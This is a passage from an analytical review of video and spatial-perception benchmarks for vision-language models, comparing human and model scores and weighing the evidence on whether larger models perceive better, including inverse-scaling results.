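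The benchmark has 6,790 minutes of video for 2,762 questions, or about two and a half minutes per question, which is not much more than the average of 1.9 minutes in VSI-Bench. So although Zhang and colleagues describe the videos as long, the difficulty probably comes mainly from having to combine views.

In August 2026, people scored 79.1 on a sample of 20 questions per task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 42.7, the best result for a model without special training, and guessing scored 20.0. The average hides an enormous spread:

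| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching overhead picture of the home | 100.0 | 98.2 | 23.2 |
| Pick the matching bare floor plan | 85.0 | 52.3 | 24.7 |
| Say which way the still picture faces on the map | 85.0 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Give the direction of a named object that is out of view | 70.0 | 22.1 | 17.3 |
| Give the distance to a named object that is out of view | 41.5 | 27.4 | 20.4 |

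The overhead pictures in the first row show furniture, colours and textures, so a model can match them to the video by recognising objects. It does much worse when the pictures show only the walls, and it does barely better than guessing on orientation. People find it hard to estimate distances in metres here, as they did on VSI-Bench.

Two of the tasks also have easier versions, in which the target is visible in the still picture and the model gets no video. Gemini 3 Pro's score for direction rose from 22.1 on the full task to 61.2 on the easier one, which means that much of its difficulty comes from combining views. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose only from 12.5 to 13.4, so it could not reliably give the direction even of a visible object. A low score on the full task can therefore have different causes in different models.

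Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 25.9 to 53.5, above Gemini 3 Pro's. The training questions came from the same generator as the test questions but used different interiors. As with VSI-Bench, some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The model still scores 26 points below people.

KilometerVision tests spatial understanding at the scale of a neighbourhood. Mahendran and colleagues took 235 walking tours from YouTube, about 288 hours of video, and cut segments of up to ten minutes, in which a person walks up to about a kilometre. They located each frame by matching it to Google Street View images. The 1,000 questions have five options each and follow a psychological theory that people get to know a new place first through landmarks, then through routes and finally as a map.

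For a landmark question, the model sees a picture of a building and must say whether it appeared in the video and how far away it now is. For one of the route questions, the model is told which way the camera points at the start, such as north, and must work out which way it points at the end. For the map stage, the model picks the line on a street map that matches the walk, or estimates the straight-line distance between start and finish. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than chance when given blank frames, so the text alone is not enough to answer the questions.

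People scored 71.3% on a sample of 337 questions. GPT-5, the best of the five models in September 2026, scored 45% with 32 frames and 57% with more. In a video of a ten-minute walk, 32 frames are more than 20 metres apart, so a whole street corner can be missing from them. The human participants watched at 30 frames per second, so 57% is the better comparison, and about half of the original gap between GPT-5 and people was due to the 32-frame limit.

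Only two models, one of them GPT-5, beat people on any task, and that task was recognising that the walk had returned to an earlier spot. The participants often missed these loops, while a model can compare the last frame with all the earlier ones. The written reasoning of two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus, suggests that they compared frames and did not keep track of the route. Models also relied on street names. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right map out of five 28.6% of the time when the maps had labels and 18.4% when they didn't, compared with 20% for guessing. Reading street signs is a form of perception and is useful to a robot, but it will not help in a park or a warehouse.

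### One broad test, and the remaining gaps

The benchmarks above each concentrate on a few abilities, while *MMSI-Video-Bench*, from December 2025, is designed to cover most of them. Its 1,106 questions use 1,278 clips from 25 public datasets and the team's own recordings. The clips range from tabletops and indoor scans to driving, sport and films. Eleven 3D vision researchers wrote every question by hand to avoid the repetitiveness of templates. The five categories are spatial layout, motion, planning, prediction, and reasoning across several videos. One question is how a dog moved while it was off camera.

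The last category is rare in other benchmarks. Some of its questions show the same place at two times, so the model has to update its memory of the place, as a robot must when it returns to a kitchen after lunch. Others show one scene from several cameras.

Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 38.0% with 50 frames per video, compared with 24.1% for guessing. The published human score is 96.4%, but the true figure is probably about 95%, because people scored below 96.4% on 12 of the 13 question types and the unweighted average is 94.8%. This correction makes little difference to the large gap between people and the model. Each type has only about 85 questions, so differences of a few points between models on a single type mean almost nothing.

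| Benchmark | Published | Main addition to VSI-Bench | Questions | People | Best model without special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanVideo-Bench | March 2025 | Flight through cities | about 5,200 | none in main results | 45.5 (Qwen-VL-Max) |
| DSI-Bench | October 2025 | Camera and objects both moving | over 1,700 | none reported | 46.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| MMSI-Video-Bench | December 2025 | Breadth, several videos at once | 1,106 | 96.4 | 38.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
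| SCP-Bench | 2026 | Unseen past and future | 2,500 | 89.6 | 66.2 (GPT-5) |
| OVO-S-Bench | June 2026 | Questions in mid-video | 1,680 | 92.2 | 59.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GST-Bench | August 2026 | New viewpoints, exact angles | 2,762 | 79.1 | 42.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| KilometerVision | September 2026 | Distances up to 1 km | 1,000 | 71.3 | 57 (GPT-5, extra frames) |

These are the scores at publication. Developers have released stronger models since, so some of the gaps have probably narrowed. The rows are not comparable with one another because the benchmarks differ in scoring, frame budget and the score expected from guessing.

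None of the seven tests lets the model act. A robot that can't tell whether a door is open can step to the side and look again, but in these tests the camera's path is already fixed. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of their benchmark. UrbanVideo-Bench does include questions about the drone's next action, but the drone never carries out the answer, so a wrong choice has no effect on what the model sees next.

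The tests also always supply a question, but a robot often needs to notice something nobody has asked about, such as a child running into its path, and decide when it matters. OVO-S-Bench leaves this skill out to test spatial memory separately.

The tests also don't cover long periods of work. The longest average input among the seven is 8.8 minutes, while a cleaning robot may work for hours. VSI-SUPER, a successor to VSI-Bench, uses videos that average nearly an hour, but it has only two tasks, recall and counting. All the outdoor questions are multiple choice, so no test in the table requires a model to estimate, without options to choose from, an approaching car's distance in metres or its speed. A drone crossing a road would need both.

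Real robots usually have motion sensors as well as a camera, but the standard form of each test supplies only pictures and text. Mahendran and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the camera's position and direction along with the video. The model hardly got better at choosing the right map, so a model may need training before it can use such readings.

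## The case that larger models perceive better

Larger models could plausibly perceive better because the language backbone has to connect what different frames show. A larger backbone might do this more reliably, recognize more kinds of object, and be better at finding the one useful detail among thousands of visual tokens. Perception could then improve with size even in a family like Qwen3-VL, where the encoder barely grows. Endo and Yeung-Levy's experiment with still images, which shrinks only the language model, also suggests that the language model's size affects perception.

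Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University built the system in *Embodied-R* (April 2025) on the claim that perceptual capability is "positively correlated with model size". They argue that reasoning depends on perception, so the model that processes the video should be large. Because training a large model on videos is expensive, they leave that model unchanged and train only a small one, which never receives the video.

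### How Embodied-R divides the work

The large model is Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The small one is Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with no vision encoder.

Before either model starts, software discards frames that add little. It finds distinctive points in one frame, looks for the same points in the next, and calculates how much the two views overlap. It keeps the new frame as a key frame only if the overlap is below a threshold. A turning drone produces more key frames than one flying straight ahead, because its view changes faster.

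The 72B model, which is given the question, then describes the key frames in order. For the first frame, it lists the objects, their attributes and their positions. For each later frame, it also receives the previous one and describes what the observer did in between, how the observer's position relative to known objects changed, whether anything new appeared, and whatever seems relevant to the question.

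The 3B model reads the question and these notes, writes out its reasoning and picks an answer. It learns to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each question, the model produces eight attempts. Software gives attempt i a reward r and compares it with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

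Attempts with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from that question.

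The actual reward also includes points for using the required format and for reasoning that supports the answer. With only a few options, the model often chose the right one even when its reasoning supported another. To check the reasoning, an untrained copy of the model is given the question and the written reasoning, and the trained model earns the extra points only if the copy also answers correctly. After the team added this reward, the share of responses whose reasoning GPT-4o judged consistent with the answer rose from 46% to 99%.

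The team tested the system on four tasks from VSI-Bench (relative distance, relative direction, route planning and appearance order) and four from UrbanVideo-Bench, including choosing the drone's next control action. They split the questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part.

The 72B model alone scored 34.8%, and the pair scored 51.1%. Guessing scores 24.0%, and the best closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40.8%. The 51.1% matches the run that used all 32 frames, without the software that discards some of them. With that software, the average fell to 20.7 frames and the score to 49.5%. Even then, answering took 158 seconds on a machine with eight data-centre chips, far too slow for a drone in flight.

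### Why the result does not isolate perception

The 3B model had trained on these eight tasks and the 72B model had not. The 16-point gain therefore shows that adding the trained 3B model helps, but not that the 72B model's perception was responsible. Zhao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning added 27.9% on the UrbanVideo-Bench tasks and 20.6% on the VSI-Bench tasks. If these are percentage points, the two models together scored about 26 before this training, which is below the 72B model alone and barely above chance.

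Small vision-language models trained on the same tasks make a better comparison, since they have to rely on their own perception:

| System | Trained on the tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | No | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on correct answers | Yes | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reinforcement learning | Yes | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on correct answers | Yes | 45.4 |
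| 72B notes read by a 3B language model | Yes (3B model only) | 51.1 |

All three trained small models beat the untrained 72B model, by 7 to 11 points. (The 72B model scores 34.8 in one of the paper's tables and 34.9 in another.) The team had removed test questions that a language model could learn to answer from the text of the training questions, so patterns in the wording probably don't explain much of the small models' lead. A 3B model evidently perceives enough to answer many questions that an untrained 72B model gets wrong.

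The best evidence that larger models perceive better is the pair's 7-point lead over the 3B vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that limited perception holds the smaller model back. That may be right, but the notes contain more than perception. They also include the observer's movements between frames, and the paper classes recalling one's past movements as reasoning. Writing notes in order also helps in itself. The pair beat the 72B model by 26 points on appearance order, perhaps because notes written frame by frame already list objects in the order they appear. On route planning, the pair scored slightly lower than the 72B model alone, 36.8 against 37.5.

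A cleaner test would keep the 3B reader and replace the 72B note-taker with a 7B or 3B one, retraining the reader each time. If the score fell steadily as the note-taker got smaller, that would support the claim that larger models perceive better, at least for note-taking. The paper doesn't include this comparison. It does show that the 7B vision-language model beats the 3B one by 3.7 points when both are trained on the same correct answers. Size helps here, but the gain could come from perception or reasoning.

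Without training, size makes almost no difference to the overall scores. Qwen2.5-VL gets 33.1 at 3B, 33.3 at 7B and 34.9 at 72B. InternVL2 gets 24.5 at 2B, 25.5 at 8B and 25.8 at 40B, and all three of its scores are within two points of guessing. Larger models could still perceive better, because the team deliberately picked tasks with long chains of reasoning and low scores, which a model might fail even if it sees more.

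Results on individual tasks partly support this reply. From 3B to 72B, Qwen2.5-VL improves from 27.9 to 40.8 on relative distance and from 38.9 to 43.9 on appearance order, while it gets worse at planning routes and at judging what would have happened on another path. But the pattern isn't consistent. The larger model is also worse at relative direction and nearly 7 points better at choosing the next control action, which hardly tests perception.

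### What the cited benchmarks show

Zhao and colleagues make the claim twice, with different references. In the introduction they cite HourVideo (a benchmark of long videos of human activity), EmbodiedCity (a simulated city for testing agents) and MMBench. The MMBench citation seems to be a mix-up, because it points to a 2023 study of how multimodal networks use computer hardware, which shares its name with a well-known test of vision-language models. Later in the paper they cite MVBench (a collection of 20 video tasks), VSI-Bench and UrbanVideo-Bench. The last two are the most relevant, because they test embodied spatial understanding and have published scores for models of several sizes within a family.

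UrbanVideo-Bench, the Tsinghua group's own benchmark, includes six sizes of InternVL2, each given 32 frames. The first row of this table is the published overall score. The other rows are unweighted means, calculated here from Zhao and colleagues' per-task scores.

| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B | 40B | 76B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 27.6 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 28.9 |
| Perception (5 tasks) | 35.6 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 39.7 |
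| Recall (5 tasks) | 32.9 | 35.4 | 31.3 | 36.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Reasoning (3 tasks) | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Navigation (3 tasks) | 29.2 | 27.9 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.7 |

The overall score never falls as the models grow, but a 38-fold increase in parameters adds only 1.3 points, a difference that chance alone could produce with about 5,200 questions. From the smallest model to the largest, perception rises by 4.1 points, more than any other group, while reasoning falls by 3.7. These changes fit the first view fairly well, but the perception gain is weak evidence of a trend because the perception score moves by four or five points between neighbouring sizes. The 4B model already has most of the gain, and the 26B model has the lowest perception score of the six.

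Most of the rise also comes from two tasks, judging how the distance to an object changed and judging which of two manoeuvres took longer. In the task closest to plain perception, the model must say whether the drone's goal is in view and, if so, where in the picture it is. The score on that task rises from 24.6 at 2B to 28.1 at 76B. Guessing scores 18.0, and the best model, Qwen-VL-Max, scores 44.7.

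Qwen2-VL shows a larger gain, from 31.9 at 2B to 36.2 at 7B, even though the 7B model received half as many frames per second. On finding what is next to a landmark, the score rose from 30.8 to 47.5. Zhao and colleagues classify that task as recall, but it depends on having seen the object. On the five tasks they classify as perception, the 7B model's mean is three points lower than the 2B model's. The drop is largest for changes in distance, where the lower frame rate may have hurt the 7B model.

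Few frames and low scores could both hide a benefit from size, and many of the InternVL2 scores are close to guessing. So UrbanVideo-Bench doesn't refute the claim that perception improves with size, but it is a poor source to cite for it. The paper makes a different point about size, which is that small open models are less stable. They score lower on their worst task than large commercial models with the same average score.

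VSI-Bench offers better support. The scores below come from the results table on the project page of Yang and colleagues, and every model received 32 frames. (The page labels InternVL2-2B as a second 8B model, but its scores match those of the 2B model in the paper.)

| Model | Overall | Object count | Relative direction | Object size | Appearance order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 28.0 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 15.4 | 5.8 |
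| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 32.4 | 47.7 | 35.2 | 47.4 | 24.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 40.2 | 43.5 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 44.6 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 35.6 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-Video 72B | 40.9 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 57.4 | 48.6 |
| VILA-1.5 8B | 28.9 | 17.4 | 34.8 | 50.3 | 24.8 |
| VILA-1.5 40B | 31.2 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 48.7 | 32.9 |
| InternVL2 2B | 26.5 | 25.7 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| InternVL2 8B | 37.5 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 48.9 | 46.4 |
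| InternVL2 40B | 37.0 | 41.3 | 32.7 | 48.2 | 44.7 |

The two LLaVA families gain 7.8 and 5.3 points from 7B to 72B. Of the other two families, one gains 2.3 points from 8B to 40B and InternVL2 loses 0.5, which makes InternVL2-40B the only model in the table that scores lower overall than a smaller model in its family. The gains are larger than those on UrbanVideo-Bench.

The strongest evidence for better perception comes from appearance order, a task that needs little geometry, on which the 72B models beat the 7B ones by 18 to 20 points. The even larger jumps from the smallest models are less informative because those models scored 5.8 and 6.3, far below the 25 expected from guessing. They must often have failed to give a valid option or favoured wrong ones, so they may have seen the objects but failed to answer in the required form.

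Estimates of object size also improve with model size in the LLaVA families, but general knowledge may explain that, since larger models often score higher even without the video. Counting is harder to do from general knowledge, and it doesn't reliably improve with model size. Counting accuracy hardly changes from 7B to 72B in LLaVA-Video and gets worse in LLaVA-OneVision, though it improves by 5 points in VILA-1.5 and by 10 in InternVL2.

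Yang and colleagues also tested what LLaVA-Video 7B and 72B remember of a room's layout, by giving them a list of object types and asking them to place each object on a 10-by-10 grid. They counted the distance between two objects as correct if it was within one grid unit of the true distance. For the closest pairs, the 7B model was correct for 50% and the 72B model for 59%, and the larger model also led in five of the other seven distance ranges. When the models drew such a map before judging relative distances, the 72B model's accuracy rose from 36% to 42%, while the 7B model's fell from 40% to 32%. If these tests used the benchmark's small set, with 50 questions per task, the changes amount to three or four questions. The grid scores are firmer evidence in favour of the larger model, though the task tests more than perception.

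### The same premise, a different division of labour

Robotics researchers differ on which ability improves with model size. In *MosaicThinker*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) also start from the premise that small models are worse at spatial tasks, and they also cite VSI-Bench, but they say that spatial reasoning improves with size. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro can match people at estimating the size of objects, while a 3B model barely beats guessing. They attribute the gap to large models knowing more, such as how big a chair usually is, and being able to use one object to judge the size of another.

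Wang and colleagues' system divides the work almost the opposite way from Embodied-R. A small model on the device picks out the objects that matter for the question, because the team considers it good enough at recognising things by appearance. Specialised networks then outline the objects and estimate their depth, software combines the frames into one sparse map, and the small model reasons over the map. The team reports accuracy improvements of up to 40% over other methods on questions that span several frames.

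Embodied-R assumes that a small model's descriptions of a video leave out details that later reasoning can't recover. MosaicThinker assumes that the small model recognises objects well enough but lacks a way to combine what it sees. Both problems would lower the same VSI-Bench score, so it can't show which premise is right. The difference matters a lot in practice because the second problem may be fixable on the device.

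### Gains within newer families

The models in the VSI-Bench table are about two years old, and newer families show larger gains from size. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 699 questions about single images and image sequences. The benchmark contains no video, so the models don't have to process hundreds of nearly identical frames. About a third of the questions test what the team calls spatial cognition, such as working out which object is in front, telling a real object from its reflection, or combining several views of a scene. The rest test planning and the order of events.

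| Family | Spatial cognition, by size | Overall, by size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (dense) | 15.1 (2B), 27.0 (4B), 29.7 (9B), 39.0 (27B) | 20.2, 43.2, 49.2, 55.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.7 (12B), 30.5 (31B) | 28.5, 43.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.3 (2B), 17.8 (8B), 22.4 (30B, 3B active) | 13.2, 17.9, 20.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 13.9 (2B), 19.3 (8B), 14.7 (30B, 3B active) | 12.6, 19.6, 17.6 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that performance improves with scale within a family that keeps the same architecture. All the dense models fit this pattern, but when mixture-of-experts models are included, neither total nor active parameter count ranks every model correctly. InternVL3.5's 30B model, which has 3B active parameters, does worse than its 8B model, as expected if active parameters determine performance. But Qwen3-VL's 30B model, which also has 3B active parameters, does better than its 8B model. Qwen3.5's 35B model,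 again with 3B active parameters, scores 49.5 overall, about level with the dense 9B model and below the dense 27B model.

Size predicts scores much less well across model families. Qwen3.5-9B scores 49.2, while Gemma-4-31B scores 43.5. At 27B, the newer Qwen3.8 scores 62.2 and Qwen3.5 scores 55.9. That 6.3-point gain is about as large as the 6.7-point gain from tripling the size of Qwen3.5 from 9B to 27B.

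Size also helps some abilities more than others. From 2B to 27B, Qwen3.5 gains 24 points on spatial cognition, 41 on the order of events and 44 on planning. Some of the spatial gain may come from better use of written reasoning rather than sharper vision. Letting models write out their reasoning first raised spatial scores by an average of 15 points across the ten models that offer the choice, and the 2B model was the only one it didn't help.

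Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the two. The team gave the models 44 questions about the relative positions of objects, each with only the view that contained the answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 41 right (93.2%) and Qwen3.8-27B got 40 (90.9%). When the team added four misleading views, the 2B model fell to 22.7% and the 27B model to 68.2%. The small model could read the useful view but usually couldn't find it or ignore the others. The two models come from different generations, and the scenes are simple computer graphics, so the experiment is weak evidence about cluttered rooms. Still, most views in a robot's video don't contain the answer, and a larger backbone may help by picking out the right one.

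This also complicates what it means to say that a larger model "perceives" better. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, both models recognise the objects, but only the larger one reliably uses what it recognised. The distinction probably doesn't matter to someone watching the robot miss the right door, but it should matter to the designer, because software that selects frames might correct the small model's failures.

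### Size comparisons on video

Larger models also score higher on most tests that use actual video, but the gains vary widely. They are modest on *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a broad test of video understanding. With 64 frames and written reasoning, Qwen3-VL scores 18.2 at 4B, 19.7 at 8B and 21.1 at 30B with 3B active parameters. Qwen3.5 scores 20.7 at 4B and 23.2 at 9B. Raising the frame budget from 64 to 512 raises the 8B Qwen3-VL model's score to 20.7, which closes most of its gap with the 30B model at 64 frames. A designer with spare computing power could therefore get a similar gain by using more frames instead of a larger model.

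Scores rise less consistently with model size on *MMSI-Video-Bench*, the hand-written test of spatial questions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B beats the 7B model in most of the published score columns, but the 32B model does worse than the 7B in most of them.

Developers' own reports need careful reading because they often compare a new small model with an old large one. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the 8B model is competitive on video with its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. The developers credit more training data, a new way of encoding positions, written time stamps and detailed captions that describe events as they happen. They allowed up to 2,048 frames per video, so the result may not hold with far fewer. The 8B model may still trail larger Qwen3-VL models, so this comparison doesn't contradict the claim that larger models perceive better within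 a family. But a robot builder choosing among the models on the market can't assume that a larger one sees better.

The largest gain appears on V-STAR, a test in which a model answers a question about a video and also marks when the relevant event happens and where in the picture. *MeSD* (2026), which presents a method for further training video models, reports that the unmodified dense Qwen3-VL models answer 22.7% of the questions correctly at 4B, 31.9% at 8B and 47.5% at 32B. The marking tasks are better evidence of perception, since a model that draws a box around the right object has presumably seen it. From 4B to 32B, the score for timing rises from 16.8 to 24.5 and the score for position from 15.9 to 30.9. However, the 8B model scores only 5.5 for position, perhaps because it had trouble with the coordinate format.

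Among these video tests, V-STAR is the best single result for the view that larger models perceive better. But after training with *MeSD*, the 4B model answers 62.1% of the questions correctly and the 32B model 66.0%, which shrinks the gap between them from 25 points to 4. The 32B model keeps a clearer lead on position, where it scores 31.1 and the 4B model 22.5.

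## The case that perception levels off or gets worse with size

A model family's average score can rise with size while its larger models do worse than its smaller ones on particular visual tasks. Researchers call this decline inverse scaling. *On the Limits of Scale* is the broadest search for it in vision-language models. In it, Saxena and colleagues tested 19 models from four families on eight benchmarks of still images, with 29,386 questions per model. The benchmarks range from university exam questions to simple recognition. One of them, BLINK, focuses on visual perception and often requires comparing several pictures.

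### Comparing two models question by question

Each benchmark sorts its questions into subtasks. For every subtask and every pair of sizes in a family, the team counted the questions that only one of the two models got right:

$$\text{net} = (\text{only the smaller model right}) - (\text{only the larger model right})$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, drop out. A positive net means the smaller model did better.

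The largest net difference between Qwen3-VL's 4B model and its 30B mixture-of-experts model is on Jigsaw, a BLINK subtask in which a model picks which of two pieces fits the missing corner of a picture. The values in the two cells where the models agree follow from their published accuracies.

| Jigsaw, 150 questions | 30B right | 30B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4B right | 81 | 45 |
| 4B wrong | 9 | 15 |

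The 4B model's net lead is 45 − 9 = 36 out of 150, or 24 percentage points, which is the gap between its 84% and the 30B model's 60%. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 9 would occur less than once in a million tries.

The team counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the subtask had at least 20 questions and the net was 5 or more. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. BLINK had the highest rate, at 14.4%, and no other benchmark reached 6%.

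Multi-view reasoning, another BLINK subtask, is the closest to what a robot needs. The model sees frames from a video and has to say whether the camera moved left or right. Qwen3-VL's 8B model beats the dense 32B model by 22.6 points, and in all four families at least one smaller model beats a larger one on this subtask. On 100 questions about driving scenes from another benchmark, Qwen's 235B model scores 14 to 23 points below every smaller model in its family. For one picture of a red traffic light, the 2B model correctly answers red, while the 235B model answers yellow.

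Qwen's own technical report also shows larger models scoring lower on some tests, as Saxena and colleagues point out. On CountBench, a counting test, the score falls from 88.4 at 2B to 84.9 at 4B and 80.5 at 8B.

### How the totals move

Total scores mostly rise with size, even on BLINK. The larger model scores higher in 74.8% of all the subtask comparisons. It leads by 5 questions or more in 5,000 of them, while the smaller model leads by that much in 375.

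| Family | Sizes | BLINK (perception) | MathVista (maths with pictures) | MMMU test (university subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4B to 235B | 66.4 to 68.8 | 70.9 to 81.5 | 48.7 to 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B to 241B | 46.7 to 57.9 | 67.2 to 76.7 | 50.3 to 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B to 27B | 43.6 to 57.4 | 48.0 to 63.0 | 39.3 to 50.6 |
| Molmo 2 | 4B to 8B | 63.5 to 59.3 | 57.9 to 64.2 | 46.3 to 48.0 |

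Qwen3-VL fits the claim that perception levels off. From 4B to 235B, it gains only 2.4 points on BLINK but 15.5 on university subjects. Molmo 2 gets worse on BLINK as it gets larger. But the other two families gain 11 and 14 points on BLINK, about as much as they gain elsewhere. All three sizes of Gemma 3 share one frozen vision encoder, so its 14-point gain must come from the larger language backbone or from any other differences in how the sizes were trained.

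So perception does level off in some families, but there is no general limit at 4B or 8B that every family runs into.

### What the strongest cases look like up close

Eight of the ten largest nets come from BLINK. The team re-ran six of these eight with the answer options in different orders, in case one of the models simply favoured option A. The smaller model stayed ahead in every run. The accuracies from those runs are more revealing than the nets, because they can be compared with guessing:

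| Subtask | Smaller and larger model | Guessing | Original order | Options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Qwen3-VL 4B, 30B (3B active) | 50 | 80.7, 64.0 | 76.0, 59.3 |
| Jigsaw | Qwen3-VL 4B, 32B | 50 | 80.7, 60.7 | 76.0, 70.0 |
| Jigsaw | Molmo 2 4B, 8B | 50 | 80.0, 58.7 | 80.7, 54.0 |
| Multi-view reasoning | Qwen3-VL 8B, 32B | 50 | 51.9, 24.1 | 49.6, 28.6 |
| Multi-view reasoning | Qwen3-VL 2B, 32B | 50 | 51.9, 24.1 | 46.6, 28.6 |
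| Spotting the real photograph | InternVL3.5 2B, 30B (3B active) | 25 | 23.5, 2.3 | 20.5, 6.8 |

The small models clearly can do the Jigsaw task, while the larger ones mostly can't. But Qwen's 32B model gains 9 points when the answer options are swapped, so some of its deficit comes from a preference for one position rather than weaker perception.

On multi-view reasoning, however, the 2B and 8B models score at chance, so they show no sign of perceiving the camera's movement. The 32B model is wrong about three times out of four, whichever order the options are in, while guessing would make it wrong only half the time. It therefore probably detects the movement but names the opposite direction. In one example consistent with this, the 2B and 32B models both describe how a thermos shifts between two frames, then draw opposite conclusions about the camera. The result is arguably evidence that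 the larger model perceives movement better. Its answers would still misdirect a drone, but a designer could fix a consistent reversal much more easily than a failure to perceive movement.

The photograph subtask has the same flaw. Neither model can pick out the real photograph among four pictures, and the larger one seems to use misleading cues to identify it.

Some errors by larger models are plainly perceptual. When asked which of two marked points had the darker surface, Qwen's 235B model placed both points on a sofa, although one was on the wall behind it, and concluded that the colours matched. That conclusion followed logically from where the model had placed the points. The 32B model located both points correctly.

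### Chance, active parameters and reasoning

The team used the same answers to select the 375 cases and to measure their strength, which makes weak cases look stronger than they are. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, the smaller one will lead by 5 or more about one time in six by chance alone. Many of the cases are about that weak. Individually, 133 of the 375 have a p-value below 0.05, meaning that equally good models would produce so large a lead less than 5% of the time. But a search of 10,434 comparisons will turn up many such leads by chance. After a correction for the whole search, 16 cases remain. By the same corrected test, the larger model is better in 2,478 comparisons.

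The "larger" model in a comparison may have fewer active parameters, as in the Jigsaw case that heads the list, where it has fewer than the 4B model. Saxena and colleagues answer this objection well by also counting only dense models. That leaves 193 cases, including Jigsaw and multi-view reasoning, or 3.5% of the roughly 5,550 comparisons between dense models, which is almost the same rate as before. If the larger model must have at least twice the active parameters, the rate falls to 2.9%. Raising the threshold to a net of at least 10 has a larger effect, leaving 132 cases and reducing the number of subtasks that show inverse scaling in three or more families from 13 to 4.

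The gap between the two sizes matters more than any of this. About 6% of comparisons between neighbouring sizes show inverse scaling, but only 9 out of 666 (1.4%) do when the smallest model of a family is compared with the largest. Performance thus typically rises with size overall, with dips at some sizes that larger models recover from. These dips still matter to a designer whose computer can hold a 4B or an 8B model and nothing bigger, because the larger of two neighbouring sizes may do worse.

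All the models answered directly, with their reasoning modes off. When the team instead asked both models to think step by step, the median net fell from 8 to 0. Of the 375 cases, 96 kept a net of 5 or more, and in 101 the larger model led by at least 5. Some of this shrinkage would probably happen on any new test, because the team had picked the cases for their large nets. In 251 cases the smaller model also got worse when it reasoned. About 42% of the BLINK cases persisted, but only 8% of those on the main set of university questions did. Written reasoning apparently helps a larger model more when it has misjudged a problem than when it has misread the picture.

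The paper offers several possible causes without choosing between them: larger models may be more easily misled by plausible wrong options, mixtures of experts may have specific weaknesses, and the mix of training data may differ between sizes. The dense-only results rule out mixtures of experts as the main cause. Plausible wrong options seem more relevant to exam questions than to the task with two jigsaw pieces. Differences in training could still explain all the visual cases, and comparing released models can't rule them out.

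### One test near its ceiling, another near its floor

In *Visual Room 2.0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate perception from what they call cognition, which is close to reasoning in the sense used here. They took 350 pictures from Reddit forums for happy, sad, funny and sarcastic posts, and wrote six questions about each picture. Three questions test perception. The first is about a simple attribute such as colour, the second is about an object, a piece of text or the type of scene, and the third requires a written description of the whole picture. The other three questions are about meaning, such as whether a caption is sarcastic or why a person is crying.

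Qwen3-VL's perception score rises from 0.80 to 0.84 between the 2B and 32B models, and its cognition score rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Li and colleagues conclude that perception has hit a structural bottleneck, while cognition keeps improving with size.

A ceiling effect explains much of the difference. The 2B model already answers 80% of the perception questions correctly, which leaves little room to improve. The 32B model cuts perception errors by a fifth (from 20% to 16%) and cognition errors by just under three tenths (from 35% to 25%). These proportional reductions are much closer to each other than the accuracy gains of 4 and 10 points. The 32B model's perception score of 0.84 is also about level with the 0.85 average of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models in the main comparison. Perhaps no model could answer most of the remaining questions.

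The scoring is another reason for doubt. A description counts as correct if it is similar enough to a reference of at most 50 words, which Anthropic's Claude 4 drafted and people checked. Similarity is the average of an automatic text comparison and a rating by Claude 4. A model could therefore lose marks for correctly describing details that the reference leaves out. The small Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 74 on this task and GPT-5 scores 69, but it is hard to believe that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has better perception.

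KidVis has the opposite problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KidVis*, wrote ten tasks that need little knowledge, with 50 questions each:

- counting body parts in altered pictures, such as a cat with five legs
- reading clocks
- counting things in cluttered scenes
- finding a shape hidden among crossing lines
- finding numbers in ascending order in a scrambled grid
- judging position, rotation and viewpoint
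- completing or checking an incomplete object
- continuing a visual pattern
- fitting jigsaw pieces
- following one line through a tangle

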